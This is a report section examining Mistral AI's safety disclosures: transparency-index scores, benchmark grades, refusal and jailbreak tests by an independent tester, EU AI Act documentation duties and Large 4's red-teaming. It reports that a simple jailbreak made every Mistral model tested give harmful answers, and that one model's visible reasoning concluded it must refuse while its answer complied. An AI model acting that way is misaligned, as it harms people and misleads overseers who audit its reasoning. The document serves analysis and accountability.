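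## How complete is Mistral's documentation by outside measures?

Mistral scored 55 out of 100 in the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and 18 in the December 2025 edition. The index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is one of the few long-running measures of how much AI companies disclose. The average score also fell, from 58 to about 41, but Mistral lost more points than any other company. Much of the drop comes from changes in what the researchers measured and how.

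By contrast, in tests of the models themselves, Mistral's newest models were refusing nearly all direct harmful requests by May 2026, although a simple jailbreak still worked on them.

### How the index works

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in October 2023 with ten developers and 100 indicators. Its second edition is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which covers 13 companies.

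Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about one piece of information, with notes on what qualifies and an example of a good answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover usage, policies and monitoring after release. Two researchers, working separately, scored every indicator. They initially agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. A company's score is its number of yes answers.

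All the points have equal weight, which can produce odd results. A full set of risk evaluations would have earned Mistral one point. The reviewers gave it the same credit for publishing a roadmap because its launch post for Mistral Medium 3 hinted that "something 'large'" would follow within weeks.

The index gives points for disclosure, whatever the content. A developer whose model failed every safety test would get the point for publishing the failures. For many indicators, a company can also score by stating that it does not do the thing in question, but it gets nothing for declining to answer. That distinction seems fair, because readers learn something about the model from "we hired nobody to label data" but not from "we don't discuss our data". Mistral scored zero on all 20 data indicators because of its stated policy of keeping its training datasets private.

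### Why the two scores are hard to compare

| | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's score | 55 | 18 |
| Average score | 58 (14 companies) | 40.69 (13 companies) |
| Model assessed | Mistral 7B, open weights | Mistral Medium 3, closed weights |
| Who prepared Mistral's report | Mistral | The index team |
| Indicators | The original 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted from old ones, 55 new |

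The first score was for Mistral's oldest and smallest model, whose files had made some of the answers public from its release. Medium 3 was Mistral's flagship when the team chose models in May 2025, and Mistral sold access to it without releasing the weights. Under the 2025 rules, all five companies with open flagships earned the point for open weights and at least three of the four points for basic information about the model. Mistral earned none of these five points, so the change from an open model to a closed one probably lowered its score by four or five points.

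Assessing only one model also meant that Mistral's other documentation often didn't count. For example, the reviewers noted that Mistral may have published a system prompt for Magistral, but they gave no point because they couldn't find one for Medium 3.

How the team gathered information mattered more. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, which made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. If Mistral was typical, up to about 17 of its 55 points came from facts it first published for the index. In 2025 Mistral submitted no report, so the team assembled one from what it could find online. Companies whose reports the team prepared scored about half as much, on average, as those that wrote their own.

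Every company could respond to its draft score, and these responses raised the average score by nearly 10 points. Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek as companies that responded at this stage but wrote no report. They don't name Mistral there, but in their acknowledgements they thank six Mistral employees, including Mensch and Lample, for engaging with the project.

The questions also became stricter. The old index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities. The new one requires developers to say which capabilities they specifically trained for, and Mistral had only described what Medium 3 was good at. Mistral named six services that offered or would soon offer the model, but got no point because the 2025 rules require the top five and the measure used to rank them.

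### How much of the fall is real

The index team wrote Anthropic's report in 2025, and Anthropic faced the same new questions but lost only 5 points. The new method therefore doesn't by itself explain Mistral's 37-point drop. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had extensive contact with the team and its models had closed weights in both years.

A second check uses six indicators based on things that have to be public anyway, such as a change log, terms of use or downloadable weights, so outsiders can score them about as well as the company can. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and those that didn't averaged 3.5. Mistral got 3, for its change log, its terms and its guidance on responsible use. By this measure it was somewhat less open than most, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 18 and 41.

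The clearest loss was upstream, where Mistral fell from 15 points to zero. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was the only other company with no upstream points. Some of Mistral's 15 points may have come from simple statements made for the 2024 index, since several companies earned points that year by saying they used no human labour to create data. Mistral could have repeated or updated such statements in 2025 but did not.

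The score of 18 may be slightly too low, because Mistral's information is hard to find. The team used an AI agent as well as human searchers, and the agent found additional material on Mistral for 12 downstream indicators. Wan and colleagues think agents do well on downstream topics because the facts are scattered over many pages, whereas upstream facts tend to be in a few long documents. A developer looking for how to use a Mistral model safely would have the same difficulty as the human searchers.

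### What the reviewers found on risk

The 2025 report on Mistral covers the subjects that matter most for safety. For each risk and mitigation indicator, and for the one on risk thresholds, the table shows Mistral's result and how many companies earned the point. Mistral Medium 3 was one of the 13 models assessed.

| Information disclosed | Mistral | Companies with the point (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
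| Risks considered during development | 0 | 9 |
| Risk evaluation, published at release | 0 | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat that evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| Outside evaluation before release | 0 | 2 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 0 | 5 |
| Mitigations added in training | 0 | 8 |
| Which risk each mitigation addresses | 0 | 5 |
| Measured effect of the mitigations | 0 | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat that measurement | 0 | 0 |
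| Protection of the weights against theft | 1 | 8 |
| Risk level that would stop or delay a release | 0 | 7 |

(The figure of two for outside evaluation before release is calculated from the companies' totals for the group.)

Mistral's only point in the table is for protecting its weights from theft, which benefits its business as well as the public. The other ten results are zeros. They are consistent with what Mistral left out of its Magistral report, which covers a model built on Medium 3.

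Many other developers also missed some of these indicators. Nine of the 13, including Google and Meta, published no qualifying risk evaluation with their models. Mistral was more unusual in not listing the risks it had considered, a simple step that nine companies took. Stanford CRFM considered counting the nine categories of Mistral's moderation service as such a list, but decided against it because they describe what the filter detects, not the risks Mistral considered while building Medium 3.

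They treated Mistral's child-safety promises in the same way, because they found no description of mitigations that it had applied to this model.

Mistral documents its models' capabilities much more fully than their risks. The launch post for Medium 3 gives scores on 14 benchmarks and the results of human comparisons with five rival models, with a breakdown by language for one of them. That earned Mistral a point that 12 of the 13 companies got. Only four got the point for risk evaluation, so the imbalance is common in the industry. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reason is commercial, because capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could make a lawsuit easier to bring.

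Mistral also documented the risks of its flagship, Medium 3, less thoroughly than those of Mistral 7B. The 2023 Mistral 7B paper at least measured refusals and moderation errors, but the reviewers found no such measurements for Medium 3, a much stronger model. The index can't measure this decline directly, because the 2025 edition merged the old questions on harm, limitations and reliability into one group and added questions on outside evaluators.

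Mistral could have earned seven of the ten missing points by admitting that it had nothing to report. Under the rules, for example, a company earns a point for saying that it hired no outside evaluators, another for saying that it sets no explicit risk thresholds, and another for saying that it added no mitigations after the main stage of training. A plain statement like the one on the Mistral Large 2 card, that the model has no moderation mechanisms, might have helped with several of these points if it was still true.

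### Points for banning tests

Three of Mistral's 18 points come from its ban on testing. The 2025 index covers bug bounties (payments to outsiders for finding flaws), processes for reporting flaws responsibly, and safe harbours (promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith). A company earns each point by describing its policy or by making clear that it has none.

The reviewers found no such statement from Mistral. They concluded from the ban in its terms of service that it had no bug bounty, disclosure policy or safe harbour, and they gave Mistral all three points for making that clear.

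The reasoning is fairly sound for the safe harbour, because a company that forbids testing is hardly promising to protect testers. It is weaker for the disclosure policy, because a company can prohibit deliberate probing and still provide an address for reporting flaws that people come across. Mistral's terms do provide an address for reporting illegal content.

These three points gave Mistral 43% on monitoring after release, the average for all 13 companies. An average score does not necessarily mean that Mistral was as welcoming to outside researchers as its competitors. Without the three points, its total would be 15, one more than the two lowest scorers, Midjourney and xAI.

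A fourth point looks doubtful for a different reason. The indicator covers how people can detect text or images that the model has generated, and the reviewers gave Mistral the point because its terms mention watermarking. But the clause they quote is about marking copies of the *model* supplied to certain customers, so that Mistral can trace them. That would help to identify a leaked copy, but it doesn't obviously help people recognise generated text.

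Mistral scored zero for describing how it had made Medium 3 safe, but it did better on safeguards that its customers can add. It earned four of the five points for downstream mitigations, slightly above the average of 75%. One was the watermarking point, and the others were for its optional safety prompt and advice on preventing jailbreaks, its security and privacy features for businesses, and its guidance on responsible use. These scores fit Mensch's argument in 2023 that safe distribution is the application developer's job.

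### A grade for Mistral Large with a filter

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how a model responds to harmful requests, which none of the measures above do. It uses prompts in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and counts the responses that break its rules.

MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the November 2024 version of Mistral Large an overall grade of "Very Good", the second-highest of five. The grade is for the French version of the benchmark, with a filter checking the model's answers.

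Most of the grades are relative to a reference system, which MLCommons made by combining the results of two small open-weight models, the safest of their size on the benchmark. "Good" means a violation rate between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Very Good" means less than half the reference rate. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

Readers can calculate the reference system's rate from the boundaries MLCommons gives for each category. For indiscriminate weapons, "Poor" begins at 90.3%, which is three times the reference rate, so the reference rate must have been about 30%.

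| Category | Violations by the reference system | Upper limit for "Very Good" |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 30.1% | 15.1% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| Violent crimes | 24.7% | 12.4% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| Hate | 9.8% | 4.9% |

A system could therefore give a violating answer to one weapons prompt in seven and still be graded "Very Good" in that category. The reference rates average 20% over the 12 categories. If each category has the same number of prompts, an overall grade of "Very Good" means that between 0.1% and 10% of responses broke the rules, a hundredfold range.

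The grade also applies to the model and the filter together. If the limit were 10% violating answers, a model that gave them to 40% of the prompts would need a filter that caught more than three-quarters of them, while a model at 12% would need one that caught just over a sixth. Both combinations would get the same grade. The result is useful to a company that plans to run Mistral Large behind the same filter, but of little use for predicting how the weights behave without it.

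MLCommons acknowledges further limits. Its experts wrote clear-cut prompts instead of using messages from real users. The benchmark assumes a malicious or self-harming user with at most moderate knowledge. An automatic grader judges the answers, which adds noise. A good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, so the system may still be unsafe.

### How the newer models respond

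In May 2026 an independent tester sent 30 harmful requests from a public benchmark to several recent Mistral models without any added filter. The benchmark's automatic grader scored the answers, and the tester checked a sample of the harmful ones by hand.

The 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, from December 2025, refused 77% of the requests, and the other two sizes did about as badly. Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, both released in spring 2026, refused between 93% and 97%, about the same share as small open models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM.

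With only 30 requests, the difference between 77% and 93% is five answers, so the percentages are imprecise. The true share of requests that the 8-billion-parameter Ministral fails to refuse could plausibly be between 11% and 41%. Small 4 and Medium 3.5 are also far larger than any Ministral model, and size may account for part of the improvement. But a real change is likely, because two newer models did well and three older ones did badly.

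A refusal rate above 90% suggests that Mistral had by then trained Small 4 to refuse, which helps to explain why its card lacks the old warning about moderation. If it did, Mistral left that safety improvement off the card, though customers would want to know about it.

The improvement did not extend to a simple jailbreak that the tester made no effort to refine. Under it, every Mistral model began to give harmful answers, and the newer models resisted no better than the older ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for how useful an answer is to someone with bad intentions, the two newest models went from 0.03 or 0.04 to around 0.5. The comparison models averaged about 0.04 under the same jailbreak, and their worst single result was 0.17.

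The same method could jailbreak Mistral's hosted chatbot, though its reasoning mode took more attempts. In one of those exchanges, the model's written reasoning ended with the conclusion that it had to refuse, but its answer fulfilled the request. This is a single example, but it adds to the doubts about using a Mistral model's visible reasoning for audits.

One person produced these findings using one type of jailbreak, and compared Mistral's models only with fairly small open ones. The models might have ranked differently under another attack. Still, the gap between 0.5 and 0.04 is too large for the small sample to explain, and it appeared in every Mistral model tested. A developer choosing between Small 4 and a rival would learn more from this gap than from the refusal rates, which made the two look the same.

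The comparison models come from companies with very different disclosure scores. IBM had the highest score in the 2025 index, 95, and Alibaba had 26, only 8 points more than Mistral. Yet both companies' models withstood the jailbreak far better than Mistral's did. The comparison is loose because the index scores describe other models from these companies, and their practices may have changed by the following spring. It does suggest that publishing more would not by itself have made Mistral's models harder to jailbreak. With a published jailbreak test, however, developers would have known about the weakness before they chose the model.

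## What does EU law require Mistral to document, and what has it published?

The EU's AI Act requires Mistral to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model. Most of the other required documentation goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. By December 2026, Mistral had published summaries for at least five models. In 2024 it also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, but it had not done so by June 2026.

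### The Seoul promise

On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI organisations, including Mistral, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation committed to publishing a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

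A company would use its framework to set thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It would also describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model. Mistral's model cards and technical reports contain no such release rule.

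Mistral missed the deadline. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) lists it, with Meta and xAI, among the majority of signatories that had not fully kept the promise. Meta had published a framework shortly before the deadline, and xAI followed with a full one in August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, 10 of the 16 original signatories had published a framework, including smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had still published nothing that METR counted.

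The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, also records "No Public Safety Framework" for Mistral. The institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies, and Mistral was one of four that didn't answer its survey. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and its panel's grades involve a good deal of judgement. But whether a framework is public is a factual question, and METR's list also shows none for Mistral. It is unclear whether Mistral has published one since.

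Mistral has a possible defence, because the commitments apply only to "frontier" models, which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and for most of this period Mistral's models did not meet that standard. That might excuse it from assessing a small model against thresholds, but its promise to publish a framework had a fixed date and did not depend on releasing a frontier model. The defence also weakened in October 2026, when Mistral described Mistral Large 4 as one of the most powerful models in the world for cybersecurity.

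The signatories also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, but Mistral's terms of service ban such testing of its products.

### What the AI Act requires for each audience

Mistral lobbied over the rules for general-purpose models in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The final law requires providers of these models to give different information to different audiences.

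| Audience | What the developer supplies | When | Does the open-source exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office (the Commission's regulator for these models) and national authorities | Technical documentation | When the AI Office asks for it | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Companies that build products on the model | Information about its capabilities and limitations | Without waiting for a request | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
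| The public | Summary of the training content | From release | No |

Developers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the exemption doesn't cover that duty either.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a form for the technical documentation and marks who may see each item. The AI Office, national authorities and customers all get the model's name, release date and general architecture, but only the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters. The others get a range. The form also has a field for evidence that a model is authentic, such as a secure hash. Mistral has published a hash with every magnet link since 2023, though a hash alone doesn't show who made the file. If Mistral gave the hashes to the AI Office, the regulator would have an official record to check copies against.

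Officials who receive this information must keep it confidential, and the Code only encourages model developers to consider publishing it. Customers can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's limitations, and a model developer that follows the Code normally has to reply within 14 days. A customer could reasonably use this right to ask Mistral for refusal rates, because how a model responds to harmful requests affects whether a product built on it is safe.

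For most models, however, the Act doesn't require Mistral to measure those rates. The standard technical documentation includes intended tasks, acceptable use, design, data and computing power. A separate part of the Act's annex covers evaluation results and adversarial testing, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The lack of harm tests for a small model such as Ministral 3 therefore means users know less about it, but doesn't by itself breach the Act.

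### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission's form describes such a licence as one that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

Apache 2.0, the licence on Mistral's four torrent releases, fits that description. The modified MIT licence for Mistral Medium 3.5 probably doesn't, because it makes exceptions for companies with high revenue. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4. If that licence restricts use or redistribution, Mistral must give its customers and the AI Office full documentation for the model, even if it poses no systemic risk.

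The case for the exemption is that publishing a model already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. They can read its settings and test its behaviour, as users did with Mistral 7B within hours. But they can't tell from the weights what text the model was trained on, which is a good reason to require the public summary even for open models.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Outside testing comes too late for such a model once its weights are public, so a regulator that wants to know about the danger in advance needs the developer's own assessment.

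### When the duties apply

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission published the Code of Practice |
| 24 July 2025 | The Commission published the template for training-data summaries |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce them |
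| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

All the models that Mistral released by torrent belong to the older group, as do Magistral and Mistral Medium 3, so Mistral has until August 2027 to document them. The duties applied to Ministral 3 and Mistral Large 3 from their release in December 2025, although the Commission could not penalise breaches for the first eight months.

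The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For open weights, a recall order could only make Mistral stop distributing the files, so requests for information before a release are likely to be more useful.

### What signatories of the Code must publish

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though signing is not conclusive proof. Mistral confirms in its training-data summaries that it has signed the Code. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

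*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, sets out the ten commitments in the safety chapter. A developer has to write a framework for managing systemic risks and notify the AI Office of it. For each model, it must then identify the risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards. It must describe all this in a model report for the AI Office before it puts the model on the market. Afterwards, it has to report serious incidents.

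This process would produce most of the safety information missing from Mistral's model cards, but the public might see little of it. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "as necessary". A company could give the AI Office a thorough report, decide that the public doesn't need a summary and still argue that it had followed the Code. Mistral has no public framework, but it may have given one to the AI Office in confidence, which would satisfy that part of the Code but not the Seoul promise.

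The Code treats open weights differently on one point. Developers must protect a model with systemic risk against theft only until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Their duty to assess what the model might do if misused continues after that.

### Did Mistral Large 4 cross the threshold?

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

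A common rule gives a rough estimate of the total:

`training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens`

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count.

In the launch post, Mistral AI's *Présentation de Mistral Large 4*, the company gives the model's size as 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The calculation is then:

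- 6 × 49 billion = 2.94 × 10^11 operations per token
- 10^25 ÷ (2.94 × 10^11) = 3.4 × 10^13 tokens, or 34 trillion

Large 4 is over the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens. The same calculation for two earlier models shows how much a model's design affects the result.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
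| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 40.7 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 34.0 trillion |

A model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to its legal class. Large 3 has more than five times as many parameters as Large 2, but Mistral could train it on three times as much text before reaching the threshold.

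Mistral does not appear to have published a token count for Large 4. A total of 34 trillion would not be unusual, since Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. With that much text, Large 4 would have needed 1.06 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

### A check using the number of chips

The hardware gives a second estimate, which doesn't depend on the amount of text:

`training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds`

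Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so utilisation is always well below 100%.

Mistral AI says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips. Franzen gives a rounder figure of 4,000 and says training took roughly two months. The chips' speed and utilisation have to be assumed. A chip of this type can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run project.

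With these numbers, the 3,800 chips perform 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 in about 30 days. Over 60 days they would perform nearly twice that many. The result depends heavily on utilisation:

| Utilisation over 60 days | Training compute | Tokens this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 × 10^25 | 17 trillion |
| 20% | 0.98 × 10^25 | 34 trillion |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 50 trillion |
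| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 67 trillion |

So Large 4 crossed the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 20% of their peak speed for the full two months. The average could have been lower if there were long interruptions, or if Mistral spent much of the time on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the chips usually run less efficiently. But if Mistral used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, the peak speed would be about twice as high, and the chips would need to average only about 10% of it. Mistral also continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after the preview, which added to the total computation.

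Large 4 therefore probably crossed the threshold, though perhaps not by much. The evidence is weaker for Large 3, which Mistral trained on 3,000 of NVIDIA's older H200 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have needed about 14 weeks to reach 10^25 operations. Mistral classifies Large 3 on its legal site only as a general-purpose AI model.

Mistral could settle the question by publishing the token count or the total compute. The AI Office doesn't have to estimate training compute, because it can request the technical documentation, which includes that figure.

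The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Mistral does not appear to have said publicly whether it has notified the Commission about Large 4 or any other model. If Large 4 is in the systemic-risk class, the Code also required a model report before the model went on the EU market, which probably means before the public preview on 6 October 2026 rather than before the release of the weights.

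### Mistral's AI governance hub

Mistral keeps its EU documents in an AI governance hub on its legal website, separate from its Hugging Face cards and developer documentation. The hub has pages for individual models, with information such as the release date, legal classification and training-data summary. For Large 3, Mistral also offers a zip file of documentation.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracks which models have a public summary. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, and "GPAI" is short for general-purpose AI. Its index had these entries for Mistral on 2 December 2026:

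| Model | Training-data summary | Grade for transparency | Grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | One for each size | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Found | C | C |
| Mistral Small 4 | Found | C | C |
| Devstral 2 and Devstral Small | Required but not found | – | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Not listed | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not listed | – | – |

The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. The last two models are on none of its lists, so it may not have checked them. A missing entry is also weak evidence because the summaries are hard to find. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the researchers had to stumble on the pages where Mistral, Google and Anthropic keep theirs. The lab reads the Commission's guidance as asking for the summary to appear alongside a model's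 other documentation.

They also credit Mistral with publishing a separate summary for each model, which makes it easier to see which information applies to which model. Google, by contrast, covers whole model families in one document. Separate summaries help little for Ministral 3, since those for its three sizes are nearly identical.

### The summary for Ministral 3 3B

Mistral released this model on 2 December 2025. A week later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argued that no meaningful summary existed for Mistral's new models, OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that only four developers had published summaries by March 2026, all for small or open-source models.

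Mistral last updated the Ministral 3 3B summary on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. (The document gives the year as 2025, which must be an error because the model did not exist then.) It is labelled "v.1", so it was probably the first version, published almost eight months late. The timing suggests that Mistral was responding more to the prospect of enforcement than to the duty itself. Other companies also published many of their summaries around that date.

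In five pages, Mistral AI discloses more about training data than it had in the Ministral 3 paper or the model cards:

- The data included public datasets, private datasets from other companies, material from Mistral's own web crawlers, user data and AI-generated text and images.
- The most recent data dates from July 2025.
- The user data came from people's use of Mistral's other products, unless they had opted out.
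- Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 produced some of the AI-generated data.

Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is the only dataset that Mistral names. Mistral wrote "NA" in the template's field for the names of its crawlers. It gives the types of the main websites it crawled, such as general-knowledge sites, academic repositories and patent portals, but doesn't list the sites themselves. This fits its policy of not disclosing its datasets.

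In the summary, Mistral ticked the box for more than 10 trillion text tokens, but the Ministral 3 paper reports between 1 and 3 trillion. Both figures could be right if the summary also counts the text used for Mistral Small 3.1, the larger model from which Mistral made this one. The summary lists Small 3.1 as a dependency but doesn't explain how Mistral counted the tokens.

### How the lab scored it

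Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed the scoring method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness reflects whether people can find and understand the information well enough to act on it, for example to enforce their copyright or data-protection rights.

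AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) gives these results, in per cent, from an evaluation on 4 August:

| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Format and access | 85.19 | 81.58 |
| General information | 73.89 | 90.91 |
| Public datasets | 48.88 | 44.44 |
| Private datasets | 66.67 | 100 |
| Crawled data | 40.35 | 39.76 |
| User data | 72.73 | 50 |
| AI-generated and other data | 57.89 | 0 |
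| Data processing | 100 | 78.57 |
| Overall | 57.93 (grade C) | 58.93 (grade C) |

Crawled data has the lowest transparency score, mainly because Mistral gave no list of domains. Without one, a newspaper can't tell from the summary whether Mistral copied its articles. Mistral also left out the names of its crawlers. It says they obey robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may fetch from a website, but a site owner who wants to exclude only Mistral needs the crawler's name to write the rule.

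None of the developers that the lab had assessed by August listed the websites they crawled, so Mistral's omission is not unusual. Its grades are also close to those of much larger companies. In the lab's December index, OpenAI's summaries generally get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's mostly get C and D+. The smaller developers Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative all have A grades, which shows that a developer can fill in the template properly, at least if it chose its data with disclosure in mind.

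The lab's grades have no legal force, so a C doesn't mean that Mistral broke the law. The Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed" summary, which leaves room for disagreement. But the European Commission's *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025) describes its template as a minimum, so leaving a field unanswered is hard to defend. According to the lab, which cites the news site Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating whether developers' summaries comply, and developers whose summaries fall short risk fines.

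### What the summary adds on safety

One field in the template directly concerns safety, a description of how the developer removed illegal content. Mistral AI writes that it chose public datasets whose creators had screened out illegal and harmful material, then applied its own filters and safety classifiers to remove what was left. Mistral's paper on Ministral 3 has no comparable description.

The answer is still too general to help a developer judge the model. Mistral doesn't say what types of content it looked for, how much it removed or how much its classifiers missed. It also doesn't mention legal but dangerous material, such as scientific papers that could help someone make a weapon. The lab gave this part of the summary 100% for transparency because the template requires only a general description of the measures, which Mistral supplied.

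## What safety information came with Mistral Large 4 in October 2026?

Mistral published a refusal rate with Large 4, which it hadn't done in its reports or model cards for Magistral, Ministral 3, Large 3 and Small 4. The model refused malicious cyber requests 96.6% of the time on average. Mistral also had outsiders red-team the model before releasing the weights, but it is unclear whether the company has published their findings. Its published safety results cover only cybersecurity.

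### From preview to open weights

Mistral launched a public preview on 6 October. Customers could send requests to the model on Mistral's servers, and Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Mistral wrote in the launch post that until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Other customers got the moderated version. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

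This was more cautious than posting a torrent link. Mistral had 23 days of Large 4 use on its own servers before people had copies it could no longer change, whereas it could learn how people used Mistral 7B only after they had such copies.

According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral observed during the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Mistral saw some actual misuse in live traffic. By either account, Mistral knew the guardrails still needed work when it released the weights, and later improvements won't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

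The schedule also raises doubts about whether the red-teaming could have stopped the release. Mistral promised the weights for the end of October while testing was still under way, and didn't say in the launch post what findings would delay them. It may have had private criteria for release that the results met.

### Which version the outsiders tested

The red-teamers probably spent most of their time testing a different version from the one people can now download. If the extra training began with the preview, Mistral had only about two days left to test the finished model. It is unclear whether Mistral sent its partners newer versions during that training.

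The difference could matter because reinforcement learning on one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others. Mistral's refusal results are somewhat reassuring because the released model refused slightly more malicious requests than the preview did. They don't show whether a jailbreak the red-teamers found in the preview still works.

The phrase "reduced moderation" is also ambiguous. Mistral may have switched off a separate filter, in which case the partners tested roughly what a downloader gets. Or it may have weakened the refusals trained into the model, making their version more permissive than the public weights. Maier notes that the reduced-moderation version is not part of the open release.

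Both kinds of test would be useful. Testing a version with weaker refusals shows roughly what an attacker could do after retraining the public weights, which is the main thing an outsider would want to know about an open model. The red-team findings may therefore be the most valuable safety information about Large 4.

Mistral AI quotes the consulting company Booz Allen, which found on its internal benchmark that Large 4 matched other leading cyber models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. The quote endorses the model's usefulness and contains nothing about misuse. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense intended to test the model in depth after the release, and comments that the open weights themselves reveal little about the model's strengths and faults.

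### The refusal results

Mistral took the cyber-related prompts from three public tests and gave them to both versions of Large 4 and four rival open models.

| Model | Average refusal of harmful cyber requests |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% (96.6% before rounding) |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

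The tests are quite different from each other:

- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. One category is malware and hacking. The test also has 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, for measuring needless refusals.
- StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests in six categories, such as violence and non-violent crimes. None of the categories is specifically about cybercrime, so Mistral must have selected the relevant prompts itself. The test's grader considers how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, as well as whether the model refused.
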